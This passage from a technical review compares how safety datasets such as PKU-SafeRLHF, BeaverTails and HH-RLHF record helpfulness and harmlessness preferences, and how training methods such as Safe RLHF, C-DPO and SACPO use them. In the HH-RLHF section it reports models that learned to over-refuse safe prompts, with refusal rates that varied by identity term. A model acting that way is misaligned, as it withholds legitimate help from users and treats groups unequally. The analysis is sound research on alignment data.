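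The forced order also keeps the ranking from being an independent check on the labels. An annotator who marks a harmless answer unsafe must repeat the mistake in the ranking unless someone flags it. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines don't state this rule, but annotators see the labels there too and have little reason to rank an answer marked unsafe above one marked safe.

### Do annotators agree more?

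Suppose two annotators both think that answer B is more helpful and answer A is less harmful. They agree when they rank the two qualities separately. But if they have to give one overall verdict, the annotator who worries more about harm picks A and the other picks B, only because they weigh the two qualities differently.

Dai and colleagues tested this by having crowdworkers give single preferences on the responses from the first training round. The table compares the agreement rates for these preferences with those for BeaverTails-330k.

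| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Single preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 69.00% | 66.53% | 61.65% |
| BeaverTails-330k | 62.39% | 60.91% | not reported |

Dai and colleagues describe their second figure as agreement on "safety". This most likely means the ranking rather than the yes-or-no safety label, because annotators of BeaverTails-330k agreed on the label far more often, in 81.68% of cases.

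If the rates measure how often two annotators choose the same answer from a pair, choosing at random would give 50%. If each pair also has one right choice and annotators make independent mistakes, an agreement rate of 69% means each annotator is right about 81% of the time, and 61.65% means about 74%. Under these assumptions, separating the two judgments helps, though both kinds of preference remain noisy.

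The BeaverTails figures make the gain in agreement look less certain. Safe RLHF's agreement rate for single rankings falls between the two BeaverTails rates for separate rankings, so separate rankings do not always produce more agreement than a single one. The Safe RLHF comparison is still the better test because it used the same responses for both kinds of judgment. But the two projects followed similar guidelines, and their rates for the same kind of ranking differ by about six points. Ordinary differences between labelling rounds can evidently be roughly as large as the gain Dai and colleagues found from separating the qualities.

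Dai and colleagues also report that researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments they inspected, but less than 80% of the single preferences. This comparison is weaker than it looks because 90% was the pass mark for separate rankings, so every accepted batch reached it by definition. Training also affects approval rates, and Dai and colleagues do not describe any training for single preferences comparable to the two months of feedback that the BeaverTails annotators needed.

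Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't seem to come naturally. Before the main labelling, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and they wrote two guides to help. Crowdworkers have to learn, for example, to judge a competent plan for a robbery as helpful even though it is harmful.

### Do the trained models win more often?

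The published comparisons use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers trained one reward model on single preferences and ran ordinary PPO. For separate preferences, they trained a reward model and a cost model and ran PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on harm during training to keep the average cost within the limit.

Dai and colleagues found that the single-preference model became notably more helpful than the starting model, Alpaca-7B, but gained much less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF model. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 compare five trained models with Alpaca-7B. The table shows how often each one won.

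| Training data and method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, safety labels, PPO-Lagrangian | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Helpfulness rankings, highest of 14 harm probabilities as cost, PPO-Lagrangian | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Helpfulness rankings, mean of 14 harm probabilities as cost, PPO-Lagrangian | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Single preferences, PPO | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PPO | 64.93% | 66.21% |

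The model trained on separate rankings is ahead of the single-preference model by about 20 percentage points in helpfulness and 14 in harmlessness. All ten percentages would be consistent with a test of 700 prompts that counted a tie as half a win. If that was the test, the sampling error would be about two points or less, far too small to explain either gap.

Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison for PKU-SafeRLHF on three Alpaca models and found a much smaller gap. Each cell gives the trained model's win rates against its starting model, first for helpfulness, then for harmlessness.

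| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate | PKU-SafeRLHF, single | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (Llama) | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 (Llama 2) | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 (Llama 3) | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, separate preferences raise the helpfulness win rate by three to six points. They raise the harmlessness win rate by five or six points on the two newer models, but by only 0.4 on the oldest. Some of these gains are larger than they look because the win rates are close to 100%. On Alpaca3, for example, the share of harmlessness comparisons that the trained model failed to win fell from 13.2% to 7.5%.

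More surprisingly, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's single preferences did better than models trained on BeaverTails' separate ones in all six comparisons. Other differences between the datasets, such as the prompts, the answers and the checking, mattered more here than having two rankings.

### What else changed between the runs

The single and separate runs differ in at least three ways besides the kind of preference. The separate runs use two scoring models instead of one, their cost model also learns from the safety labels, and PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight on harm during training. Any of these could produce a better model.

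Dai and colleagues also trained models on the separately labeled data with the weight on harm fixed in advance, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF's adjustable weight. The data were the same throughout, so the training method must account for part of Safe RLHF's advantage.

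BeaverTails also tested PPO-Lagrangian with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category, in place of the cost model. Harmlessness fell from 82.57% to 64.50% when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities, and to 59.07% when it was their mean. The mean probably did worse because it scores an answer that is risky in several categories as more harmful than one that is very dangerous in a single category.

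This is good evidence that harmlessness rankings make a better cost signal than category labels alone. Dai and colleagues also found that a safety classifier's scores reduced harm much less effectively than their cost model. But both BeaverTails models with classifier costs did worse on harmlessness than the single-preference model, so keeping helpfulness and harm apart in the data did not help much when the harm score was poor.

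The printed formula for the cost model in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment contains only the safety-label terms, not the harmlessness comparisons. This is probably a slip, because the paper elsewhere describes the cost model as trained on pairwise rankings. Taken literally, though, the formula would mean that the "dual-preference" models never used the harmlessness ranking.

GPT-4 judged the BeaverTails comparison and the win rates in Dai and colleagues' comparison of methods. The PKU-SafeRLHF paper does not name the judge for its table. If that judge was also GPT-4, it was grading models trained on labels it had helped suggest. The training settings for PKU-SafeRLHF also list only one random seed, so the smaller differences could partly be due to chance.

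Later comparisons often start from data that already has separate rankings. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), for example, compares Safe RLHF with several newer methods, all using the two rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF. This comparison helps a developer choose a method, but it does not test whether two rankings are better than one.

### A cleaner test

An experiment to isolate the effect of the data would need at least four kinds of run on the same response pairs:

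| Run | Preferences | Safety labels | Weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Single | Not used | None |
| B | Separate | Not used | Fixed |
| C | Single | Used | Adjusted during training |
| D | Separate | Used | Adjusted during training |

The published experiments compare run A with run D. Comparing A with B would test the rankings without the labels or the adjustable weight. Run C would take its reward from the single preferences and its cost model from the safety labels alone, so comparing C with D would show what separate rankings add once the labels are available.

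For run B, the combined score is *r* − ν*c*, where ν is a fixed weight on harm. The researchers would need to set ν to the value at which this score best predicts the recorded single preferences. Otherwise B might win on harmlessness only because it gives harm more weight than the annotators did. The missing safety labels would not be needed, since a fixed weight does not require a zero point.

PKU-SafeRLHF already includes single and separate preferences on the same response pairs, so most of this experiment would need no new labels. However, its single preferences may be unusually good because the annotators who gave them also ranked the two qualities separately. A stricter test would use new annotators for the single preferences. It would also compare the methods at equal cost, because the money spent on two rankings per pair could buy single preferences on more pairs. The experiment would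 need several random seeds for each method, and human judges who don't know which model wrote which answer.

A fair test might well find only a small difference between A and B. If annotators weigh helpfulness and harm consistently, a model trained on their single preferences learns *r* − ν*c* directly. Separate rankings would then help mainly by letting a developer change ν later without having the responses ranked again. This is probably the best reason to collect them, but win rates at one value of ν do not measure it.

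### HH-RLHF: two qualities on different conversations

Anthropic's HH-RLHF also distinguishes helpfulness from harmlessness, but it collected the two judgments on different conversations. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, describes the procedure. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the better of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful reply, without being given a definition of harm. The helpful part makes up about 73% of the data.

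No conversation has both judgments, so the data cannot show which replies are both helpful and harmful. A model can do well on both parts by recognising the topic, answering fully when the conversation is about cooking and avoiding an answer when it contains slurs or crime. The audit found this difference in vocabulary between the two parts. It also found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part.

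Chehbouni and colleagues then read about 4,200 randomly chosen conversations whose final reply had won the harmlessness comparison:

| Winning reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

These categories are partly subjective. The researchers labelled most conversations only once. When they labelled 400 of them again, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the overall share in each category hardly changed. One would expect a large harmful group from rankings without safety labels.

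As part of the audit, Chehbouni and colleagues also tested what models learn from the data. They used DPO to train three older models, which had no extensive safety training, on either the helpful part or the full dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which merely sound dangerous. GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing after training on the helpful part. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts, but also 34% of the safe ones. Pythia and OPT showed the same pattern.

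Many of these refusals were failures to understand the question. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model responded that it was sorry but did not understand. The test detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could count these confused replies as safe. The models had probably learned to respond this way from the unhelpful replies that won so many comparisons.

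Refusals also varied by the group mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that said "African American" and 20% of those that said "older". Removing conversations with such identity terms from the training data reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every term. In GPT-2, the removal also cut refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 61% to 49%, so part of the improvement came from refusing less in general.

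These findings are consistent with the BeaverTails experiment, in which the model trained on HH-RLHF often declined to answer or gave too little detail. That model performed about as well as the single-preference model, which used the same kind of PPO training. The comparison somewhat favours BeaverTails, because HH-RLHF consists of longer conversations and the test used single provocative questions. Still, it suggests that collecting helpfulness and harmlessness judgments on different conversations is little better than collecting one overall judgment.

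Chehbouni and colleagues also examined BeaverTails and report that 45% of its preferred answers were harmful, nearly the same share as in HH-RLHF. This figure needs checking because about 45% of all BeaverTails answers are safe and 55% unsafe, so the labels may have been swapped. The figure could still be right, since the forced order makes preferred answers safer than average. Even then, the safety labels in BeaverTails identify the harmful preferred answers, and HH-RLHF has no such labels.

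An automatic classifier found 19% of the safe BeaverTails answers unhelpful. In HH-RLHF, about 79% of the preferred replies that were not harmful were unhelpful. The comparison is rough because the classifier was trained on HH-RLHF conversations and made many mistakes even on those. The answers in the two datasets also came from different models, which may explain part of the gap.

In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues also object to treating privacy leaks, racist remarks and instructions for crime as one quantity called harm, because these problems may need different remedies. The objection applies to both datasets. BeaverTails records categories of harm, and PKU-SafeRLHF adds severity levels, but the harmlessness ranking in each still puts all kinds of harm on one scale. An annotator may have to decide whether a response containing an ethnic slur is worse than one revealing a stranger's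 home address, and the cost model learns that judgment as a difference between two scores.

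## Where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict

The helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict when one response is more helpful and the other is less harmful. This can happen even when every annotator agrees on both labels. Clearer guidelines or a second opinion can often resolve a disagreement between annotators about which response is more helpful, but more careful labelling would not remove a conflict between the labels, because it comes from the request itself.

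Agreeing and conflicting pairs are hard to tell apart in recorded data, because an error in either preference can make an agreeing pair look conflicting, or the reverse. Under the assumptions that the previous section used to interpret agreement rates, a recorded preference in BeaverTails-330k is right about 75% of the time for helpfulness and 73% for harmlessness. Exactly one of the two preferences would then be wrong in about 38% of pairs. The real figure may be lower, because the same annotator gives both rankings, and misreading an answer can reverse both and leave the pair's type unchanged. Even so, a recorded conflict in any single pair is weak evidence of a real one.

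### Six types of pair

The safety labels sort pairs into three groups, and the preferences split each group in two.

| Safety labels | More helpful response | Conflicting? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | The less harmful one | No | A clear explanation beats a vague one on both counts |
| Both safe | The more harmful one | Yes | A frank answer about a risky sport against a more cautious one |
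| Both unsafe | The less harmful one | No | A coherent answer with a mild slur against an incoherent, vicious one |
| Both unsafe | The more harmful one | Yes | A detailed plan for a crime against a sketchy one |
| Mixed | The safe one | No | Sound legal advice against a poor tip for breaking the law |
| Mixed | The unsafe one | Yes | A complete drug recipe against a bare refusal |

The papers that introduced BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF give no counts for these six types. Dai and colleagues chart the safety labels of the pairs from each of their three training rounds. They also state that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in most scenarios, but they don't give a breakdown that readers could use to check this. Anyone who downloads PKU-SafeRLHF could fill in the table in a few minutes, since each record contains both preferences and both safety labels.

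In an experiment on routing requests between a helpful model and a more cautious one, Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, found 3,552 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF whose answers differ in severity and whose more helpful answer is not the safer one. The dataset has 73,907 training pairs and 8,211 test pairs, according to Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MidPO*, so at least 4.3% of all pairs conflict. The count leaves out conflicts between answers of equal severity, and it would miss others if it covered only part of the release. If it covered only the test set, for example, 43% of those pairs would conflict in this way.

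The share of safe answers in each dataset gives a rough estimate of the sizes of the three larger groups. The table shows the sizes expected if the two labels in a pair were independent.

| | BeaverTails-30k | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled safe | 42.68% | about 54% |
| Both safe, if independent | 18% | 29% |
| Both unsafe, if independent | 33% | 21% |
| Mixed, if independent | 49% | 50% |

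The safety labels of the two answers in a pair are surely not independent. Two answers to the same dangerous question are more likely to have the same label than two random answers, which lowers the proportion of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter that picks dissimilar answers probably raises that proportion.

The share of mixed pairs in BeaverTails also probably has an upper limit. The 30k release has 30,144 comparisons for 30,207 answers, almost exactly one each, which is what annotators would produce by ranking answers in groups of three. A group that contains both labels yields two mixed pairs and one pair with matching labels, so if annotators did work in threes, at most two thirds of the pairs can be mixed.

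The proportions also depend on the model that wrote the answers. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from the researchers' final model. If the harm labels within each pair were independent, the expected share of mixed pairs would fall from 50% to under 5%. A model that rarely gives harmful responses therefore produces few mixed pairs. The researchers wrote new adversarial prompts for the second and third rounds, which helped to expose the remaining weaknesses.

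### Two printed records

Ji and colleagues print two complete records from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the first, the bribery record, the advice to see a lawyer won both the helpfulness and the harmlessness preference, so the pair is mixed but its labels do not conflict.

In the second record, the user wants to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses help. Response A describes one attack from the first deception to full control of the system, and mentions avoiding detection. Response B names several methods but doesn't explain any of them fully. Annotators marked both responses unsafe, with the same two harm categories and the same severity level, "severe". They preferred A for helpfulness and B for harmlessness. The record doesn't include their reasons, but they presumably made both choices because A is more complete.

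This second conflict appears only in the rankings, because both answers have the same labels, categories and severity levels. Overman and Bayati's count would leave it out. Neither record shows the textbook conflict, in which a dangerous answer is ranked as more helpful than a safe one.

### How a refusal becomes helpful

The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines tell annotators that safety often conflicts with accuracy, information and instruction following, especially when the question is unsafe. They give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions. A correct and complete answer fully meets the other three criteria, but an answer becomes less safe as it improves on them.

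The same guidelines also reduce the conflict by counting an explained refusal as more helpful than a bare one. Annotators who apply this idea to mixed pairs will sometimes mark the safe answer as both more helpful and more harmless, as they did in the bribery record. The rule compares two refusals, so it doesn't strictly require this, but it lets annotators credit a good refusal as helpful.

*RMB* (2024), a benchmark for testing reward models, reduces conflict through the way it scores harmlessness. If two responses are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance gets the higher harmlessness score. This rule is meant to keep harmlessness from coming at the expense of helpfulness, and it is a sensible way to teach good refusals. It also means that a low conflict rate may reflect the labelling rules as much as the answers, and that conflict rates from datasets with different rules are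 not comparable.

Ji and colleagues found no tendency for unsafe answers to get higher helpfulness scores, even though the BeaverTails rules require annotators to ignore harm when they judge helpfulness. They trained a reward model on nine tenths of the preference data, scored the remaining tenth, and reported that the reward was "not significantly correlated" with the safety label. They show the score distributions but give no correlation coefficient.

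Helpfulness and harmlessness labels can show little correlation overall, likely in part because a dataset can mix two kinds of question. Many provocative questions have a complete answer that is also safe. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, for example, Alpaca-7B proposed affordable housing, treatment for mental health and addiction, and help from local communities. Other questions, such as a request for a drug recipe, have no complete answer that is safe.

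The finding says less about conflicting pairs than it seems to, because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Safe answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 3, 3 | 4 |

The safe and unsafe answers both average 2, so the correlation is zero. But within each prompt, every unsafe answer scores one point higher than every safe one, so all the mixed pairs conflict. This could happen with a real reward model, because pairwise training doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. If the lack of correlation also held within prompts, roughly half of the mixed pairs in BeaverTails would conflict. Counting the conflicting pairs directly would be a much better test.

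### What each type can teach

Conflicting pairs are where the weight on harm makes a difference. Suppose response B is more helpful than response A by Δr and more harmful by Δc. The combined score *r* − λ*c* favours A when

$$\lambda > \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta c}.$$

If response B is more helpful than response A by 2 points but more harmful by 4, A ranks higher once λ, the weight on harm, exceeds 0.5. If A is both more helpful and less harmful, it ranks higher at every nonnegative λ. Tightening the limit on harm therefore changes the order only of pairs whose labels conflict. The labels record which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, but not by how much, so the reward and cost models have to estimate the two gaps from many pairs.

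Rankings can help separate harm from unhelpfulness only if some pairs conflict, meaning that the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. If a developer removed every such pair, the reward model and the cost model would train on the same comparisons, and the more helpful response would always be the less harmful one. From these rankings alone, the cost model would tend towards *c* = −*r*. The combined score *r* − λ*c* would then become (1 + λ)*r*, so raising λ would stretch the scores without changing the order of any two responses. Safety labels would still pull the cost model away from this result.

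A summarisation experiment in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows a similar effect. It tests MAESTRO, a method meant to cover a range of weightings between two objectives. When the two reward models mostly ranked summaries in the same order, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and training a separate model for each weighting spread the results only slightly. This shows that a method cannot find a trade-off between objectives if the reward scores don't reflect one. The objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the source, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

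What a learner should do with a conflicting pair also depends on the form of the safety constraint.

| Conflicting pair | Limit on every response | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Prefer the more helpful response | Depends on λ |
| Mixed | Prefer the safe response | Depends on λ |
| Both unsafe | Allow neither | Depends on λ |

If a limit on harm applies to every response and only one of two answers is safe, the safe one is preferable however helpful the other is. If both are safe, both are permitted, so their harmlessness ranking no longer matters. If the limit applies to the average instead, the ranking still matters, because very safe answers offset more harmful ones. The same labeled pair can therefore require different training depending on which limit the developer uses.

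Pairs with two unsafe answers are the least useful for teaching a model what to say. DPO on the harmlessness preference in the database record would raise the probability of the vague attack advice relative to the detailed version. That is some improvement, but the pair contains no refusal for the model to learn from. The pair is more useful for training the cost model.

Anthropic had a related problem with its HH-RLHF data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that training raised the model's harmlessness scores to the very top of the range in the comparison data, where examples were scarce, but left its helpfulness underdeveloped. More of the same data would not have supplied these high-scoring examples, because crowdworkers had been choosing the *more* harmful reply. The researchers hoped to have crowdworkers choose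 the best possible reply in future, so that models could learn to persuade a hostile user to reconsider instead of simply refusing the request.

Several training methods treat pair types differently. *Suan* (2026) reports that SafeDPO discards pairs with two unsafe answers, and *BSO* (2026) reports that SafeDPO's extra safety margin affects only mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe answer. Qi and colleagues train separate components of their model for safety and helpfulness, and use only mixed pairs for the safety component. The preferred answer in a mixed pair is at least one that the annotators considered acceptable.

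### Training only on pairs that agree

Some researchers remove conflicts from the training data because the two labels pull the model in opposite directions. The DPO gradient makes this precise. Write *q* for the probability that the model's current scores assign to A winning, and *Y* for the label, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if B does. The gradient of the loss on that pair is

$$(q - Y)\,h,$$

where *h* is a direction in the space of the model's parameters. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, point out that *h* is the same for every objective. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels can therefore only push along the same line, forwards or backwards.

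Suppose training gives weight *w* to a helpfulness preference for A and 1 − *w* to a harmlessness preference for B. The combined gradient is

$$w(q-1)h + (1-w)qh = (q-w)h.$$

The gradients from the two labels cancel when *q* = *w*. With equal weights, the pair pushes the model towards indifference between the answers, which is the trade-off that the developer chose by setting *w*. If both labels favour A, the gradient is (*q* − 1)*h*, which does not contain *w*.

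According to Vu and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute poorer trade-offs to conflicting preferences and construct new responses that do not conflict. Reward Consistency Sampling instead filters the existing pairs, keeping a pair only if the preferred response scores at least as high as the rejected one on every objective.

The filter discards far more data as objectives are added. *STAGE* (2026) applied a version of it to 15 objectives, with 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. That gives 2.4 million possible pairs, but fewer than 2,000 training examples survived the filter and the experiment's other sampling limits. The researchers then changed the method to get back to 20,000 examples. If the rankings for 15 objectives were independent, all 15 would match on only one pair in 16,384. Two independent rankings would match on half of all pairs, so a developer who uses only helpfulness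 and harmlessness would lose much less data to the filter.

On dangerous prompts, the filter drops every mixed pair in which the unsafe answer is more helpful, including the first section's example of a refusal paired with a competent guide to violent crime. In the mixed pairs that remain, the safe answer is also the more helpful one, so training on them gives a model no examples of rejecting a more helpful answer because it is dangerous.

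Noisy labels complicate this picture, because a pair with a real conflict can slip through the filter by mistake. Suppose the two preferences follow separate Bradley-Terry models with independent noise. Let *d_r* be A's advantage in helpfulness and *d_s* its advantage in harmlessness. The odds that both labels favour A, compared with both favouring B, are

$$\frac{\sigma(d_r)\,\sigma(d_s)}{\sigma(-d_r)\,\sigma(-d_s)} = e^{d_r+d_s}.$$

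Among the remaining pairs, A therefore wins with probability σ(*d_r* + *d_s*). DPO on these pairs would learn the sum of the two scores, *r* − *c*, with a weight of 1 on harm.

If response A is 2 points less helpful and 3 points less harmful than response B, the two labels agree only about 16% of the time. When they agree, they favor A 73% of the time, as its net advantage of 1 point predicts. Agreeing labels can therefore reflect a trade-off, but such a pair is kept only when at least one label contradicts the underlying scores, so more accurate annotators would leave less of this information in the data. Harmlessness also has a fixed weight of 1 relative to helpfulness, which the developer can't adjust to meet a particular limit on harm.

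*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a comparable result for different types of users. A loss that uses only the cases where all types agree leads to the right model given enough data, but it discards the rest. The paper proposes training a separate reward model for each type and relabeling the pairs with a weighted average of the scores. This closely resembles keeping separate reward and cost models, although those represent two qualities judged by one annotator rather than different types of users.

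Relabelling can also produce a dataset without conflicts. To train the component that balances their method's safety and helpfulness parts, Qi and colleagues keep the helpfulness order if a safety model scores the more helpful answer as safe, and reverse it otherwise. This works when one answer is safe and the other is unsafe. But when both are unsafe, the rule prefers the less helpful answer, even if it is also more harmful.

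Vu and colleagues argue for keeping conflicts and choosing among them. Their method considers helpfulness and harmlessness labels for a pair separately, and pays for a label only if it is expected to change the model in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. If the model already favours a detailed dangerous answer with probability 0.9, a helpfulness label for that answer would change the model little, while a harmlessness label against it would change the model a lot, so only the harmlessness label is worth buying.

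The paper tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, using three models with three to nine billion parameters and 1,800 labels per run. On all three models, the method achieved a higher average reward than random selection and two earlier selection methods. None of these alternatives is designed to drop conflicting pairs, so the comparison supports the method's way of selecting labels more than it supports keeping conflicts. The paper's separate analysis of conflicts is more relevant to whether to keep them, and it concludes that excluding them indiscriminately can make the trained model worse.

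The results for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, also show a trade-off. Compared with random selection, the method raised the lower of the two rewards from 3.79 to 7.66, but raised their average only from 8.27 to 8.71. If the average weights both rewards equally, the higher one must have fallen from about 12.8 to 9.8.

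## How training methods turn the labels into a training signal

The first section's example record pairs a refusal, response A, with a competent guide to violent crime, response B. Annotators preferred B for helpfulness and A for harmlessness, and they labelled A safe and B unsafe. A training method has to turn these fields into a push on the model's probabilities, and it can easily push the wrong way. To compare the methods, suppose that fitted reward and cost models give the two responses these scores:

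| | Helpfulness score *r* | Harm score *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Response A, the refusal | 1 | −2 |
| Response B, the guide | 3 | 2 |

The gaps match the previous section's example, so A has the higher combined score *r* − λ*c* once λ exceeds 0.5.

### The two terms of the cost model's loss

The reward model learns from this record only that B won on helpfulness. The cost model learns from the harmlessness preference through the ranking term of its loss, −log σ(*c_B* − *c_A*). It learns from the safety labels through the classification term, −log σ(*c_B*) − log σ(−*c_A*). Dai and colleagues' imaginary boundary response enters the classification term only as a cost of zero, so nobody has to write it.

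On its own, the classification term measures how sure annotators are that a response is unsafe, not how harmful it is. If a share *p* of annotators would mark a response unsafe, this term is smallest at *c* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For example, if 95% would mark a crude insult unsafe and 95% would mark a workable plan for an attack unsafe, the labels alone give both a cost of 2.9. If 90% also rank the plan as more harmful than the insult, the full loss gives the plan a cost of about 4.2 and the insult about 2.4, both still above zero.

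The PKU-SafeRLHF paper's formula is missing the ranking term, most likely because Ji and colleagues dropped a line when they copied the formula from Dai and colleagues. Their wording closely follows that of Dai and colleagues, whose formula runs over two lines with the ranking term on the first. A rebuilt cost model needs both terms, because a model trained with the printed formula would give the insult and the attack plan the same cost.

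Safe RLHF uses the labeled responses only to train its two scoring models, then runs reinforcement learning on newly generated responses. Offline methods train directly on the labeled responses, so each pair needs a single preferred response.

### C-DPO: new labels from a combined score

C-DPO, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, decides by combining the two scores. For a given λ, it computes *r* − λ*c* for each response and draws a new preference label from the Bradley-Terry model. For the example record, the new label favours B with probability σ(2 − 4λ):

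| λ | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Chance that the new label favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% |

The label is drawn at random, even though the scores already show which response is better, because DPO uses only wins and losses and infers the size of a score gap from how often each response wins. If the better-scoring response always won, the data would not show how large the gap was.

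C-DPO then trains the model on the new labels with ordinary DPO, compares the average cost of the model's responses with the limit, adjusts λ, and repeats the relabelling and training. Each comparison needs fresh responses from the newly trained model, so the method is not purely offline. It also needs a full DPO run for every value of λ.

Liu and colleagues report results for λ = 0.4 and λ = 1, which fall on opposite sides of the example record's turning point. At λ = 0.4, the average reward was 4.26 and the average cost was −0.58. At λ = 1, they were 2.90 and −9.47. They call 0.4 the best setting for a cost limit of zero. The average cost does meet that limit, but it is just below zero with a spread of ±16.70, so a large share of the responses was almost certainly unsafe.

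C-DPO's limit covers only the average, so *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) overstates the method's strength when it credits it with explicit safety guarantees. The proof also assumes a relabelled dataset large enough to reproduce the combined score perfectly, and that score comes from two fitted models, which have errors too.

### The one-shot dual method: finding λ before training

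Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* how to find λ first and then train once, instead of repeating training runs just to find λ. Their constraint requires the trained model to be safer on average than the reference model by a chosen margin.

The shortcut uses the exact solution for a fixed λ,

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

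The trained model is the reference model with each response reweighted by its helpfulness and harmlessness scores. A developer can therefore collect responses from the reference model, score them, and calculate how harmful the trained model would be on average without training it.

Suppose the reference model answers the example prompt with A half the time and B half the time. A has a cost of −2 and B has a cost of 2, so the average cost is 0. If the developer sets an upper limit of −1 on the average, B's share has to fall to 25%. With β = 1, the formula gives B a share of σ(2 − 4λ), which equals 25% at λ ≈ 0.77.

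With many prompts, the same calculation becomes the minimisation of a function of λ,

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where *h* is the amount by which a response exceeds the required safety margin. The function is convex, so its graph has a single valley, and its slope at any λ is the average of *h* under the corresponding trained model. At the bottom of the valley, the model meets the margin exactly, unless λ = 0 is already safe enough. Huang and colleagues illustrated the calculation with responses from an Alpaca-7B model to 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, apparently 128 per prompt, and the search for λ converged quickly at several margins.

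They also warn that the usual update rule can let λ fall below zero, in which case training would reward harm. Their own search prevents this, but it is probably least reliable when β is small. Dividing the scores by 0.1 makes the weights differ enormously, so a handful of the 128 responses may decide the estimate.

Once λ is known, the rest is ordinary training on *r* − λ*c*. According to *BSO*, the method builds new preference pairs from this combined score. At λ = 0.77, it would label A as preferred in the example record about three times in four.

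The method has two versions, MoCAN and PECAN. MoCAN takes its scores from existing reward and safety models, so it uses the safety labels indirectly if those labels helped to train the safety model. PECAN uses the two sets of preferences without separate scoring models, because scores can be computed from the probabilities of a model trained with DPO. Since the constraint is a margin over the reference model, PECAN can also work without the safety labels, but it has no fixed boundary between safe and unsafe.

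### SACPO: one preference after the other

SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on the two preferences in turn. As *BSO* describes it, the first stage aligns the model for helpfulness and the second realigns the result for safety. Splitting the exact solution into two factors shows why this can work:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]\; e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

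The bracketed term is the model that DPO on helpfulness preferences would produce. A second DPO run can use that model as its reference and train on harmlessness preferences, with β/λ in place of β. A smaller coefficient in this second run therefore puts more weight on harmlessness.

With the numbers from the previous example, B's share rises from 50% to 88% in the first stage and falls to 25% in the second, so after the first stage the model usually gives the dangerous answer. With perfect training, the order of the stages would make no difference, because multiplying in either order gives the same product. In a real run, the second stage has to undo part of the first, and it may not undo exactly the right part.

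If both stages use plain DPO, training does not use the safety labels. The developer sets the weight on harm through β and must test the finished model to see whether it meets a limit.

### SafeDPO: swap, drop and add a margin

SafeDPO takes the opposite approach and discards the harmlessness ranking. Kim and colleagues start from the helpfulness preferences and apply three rules:

1. If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
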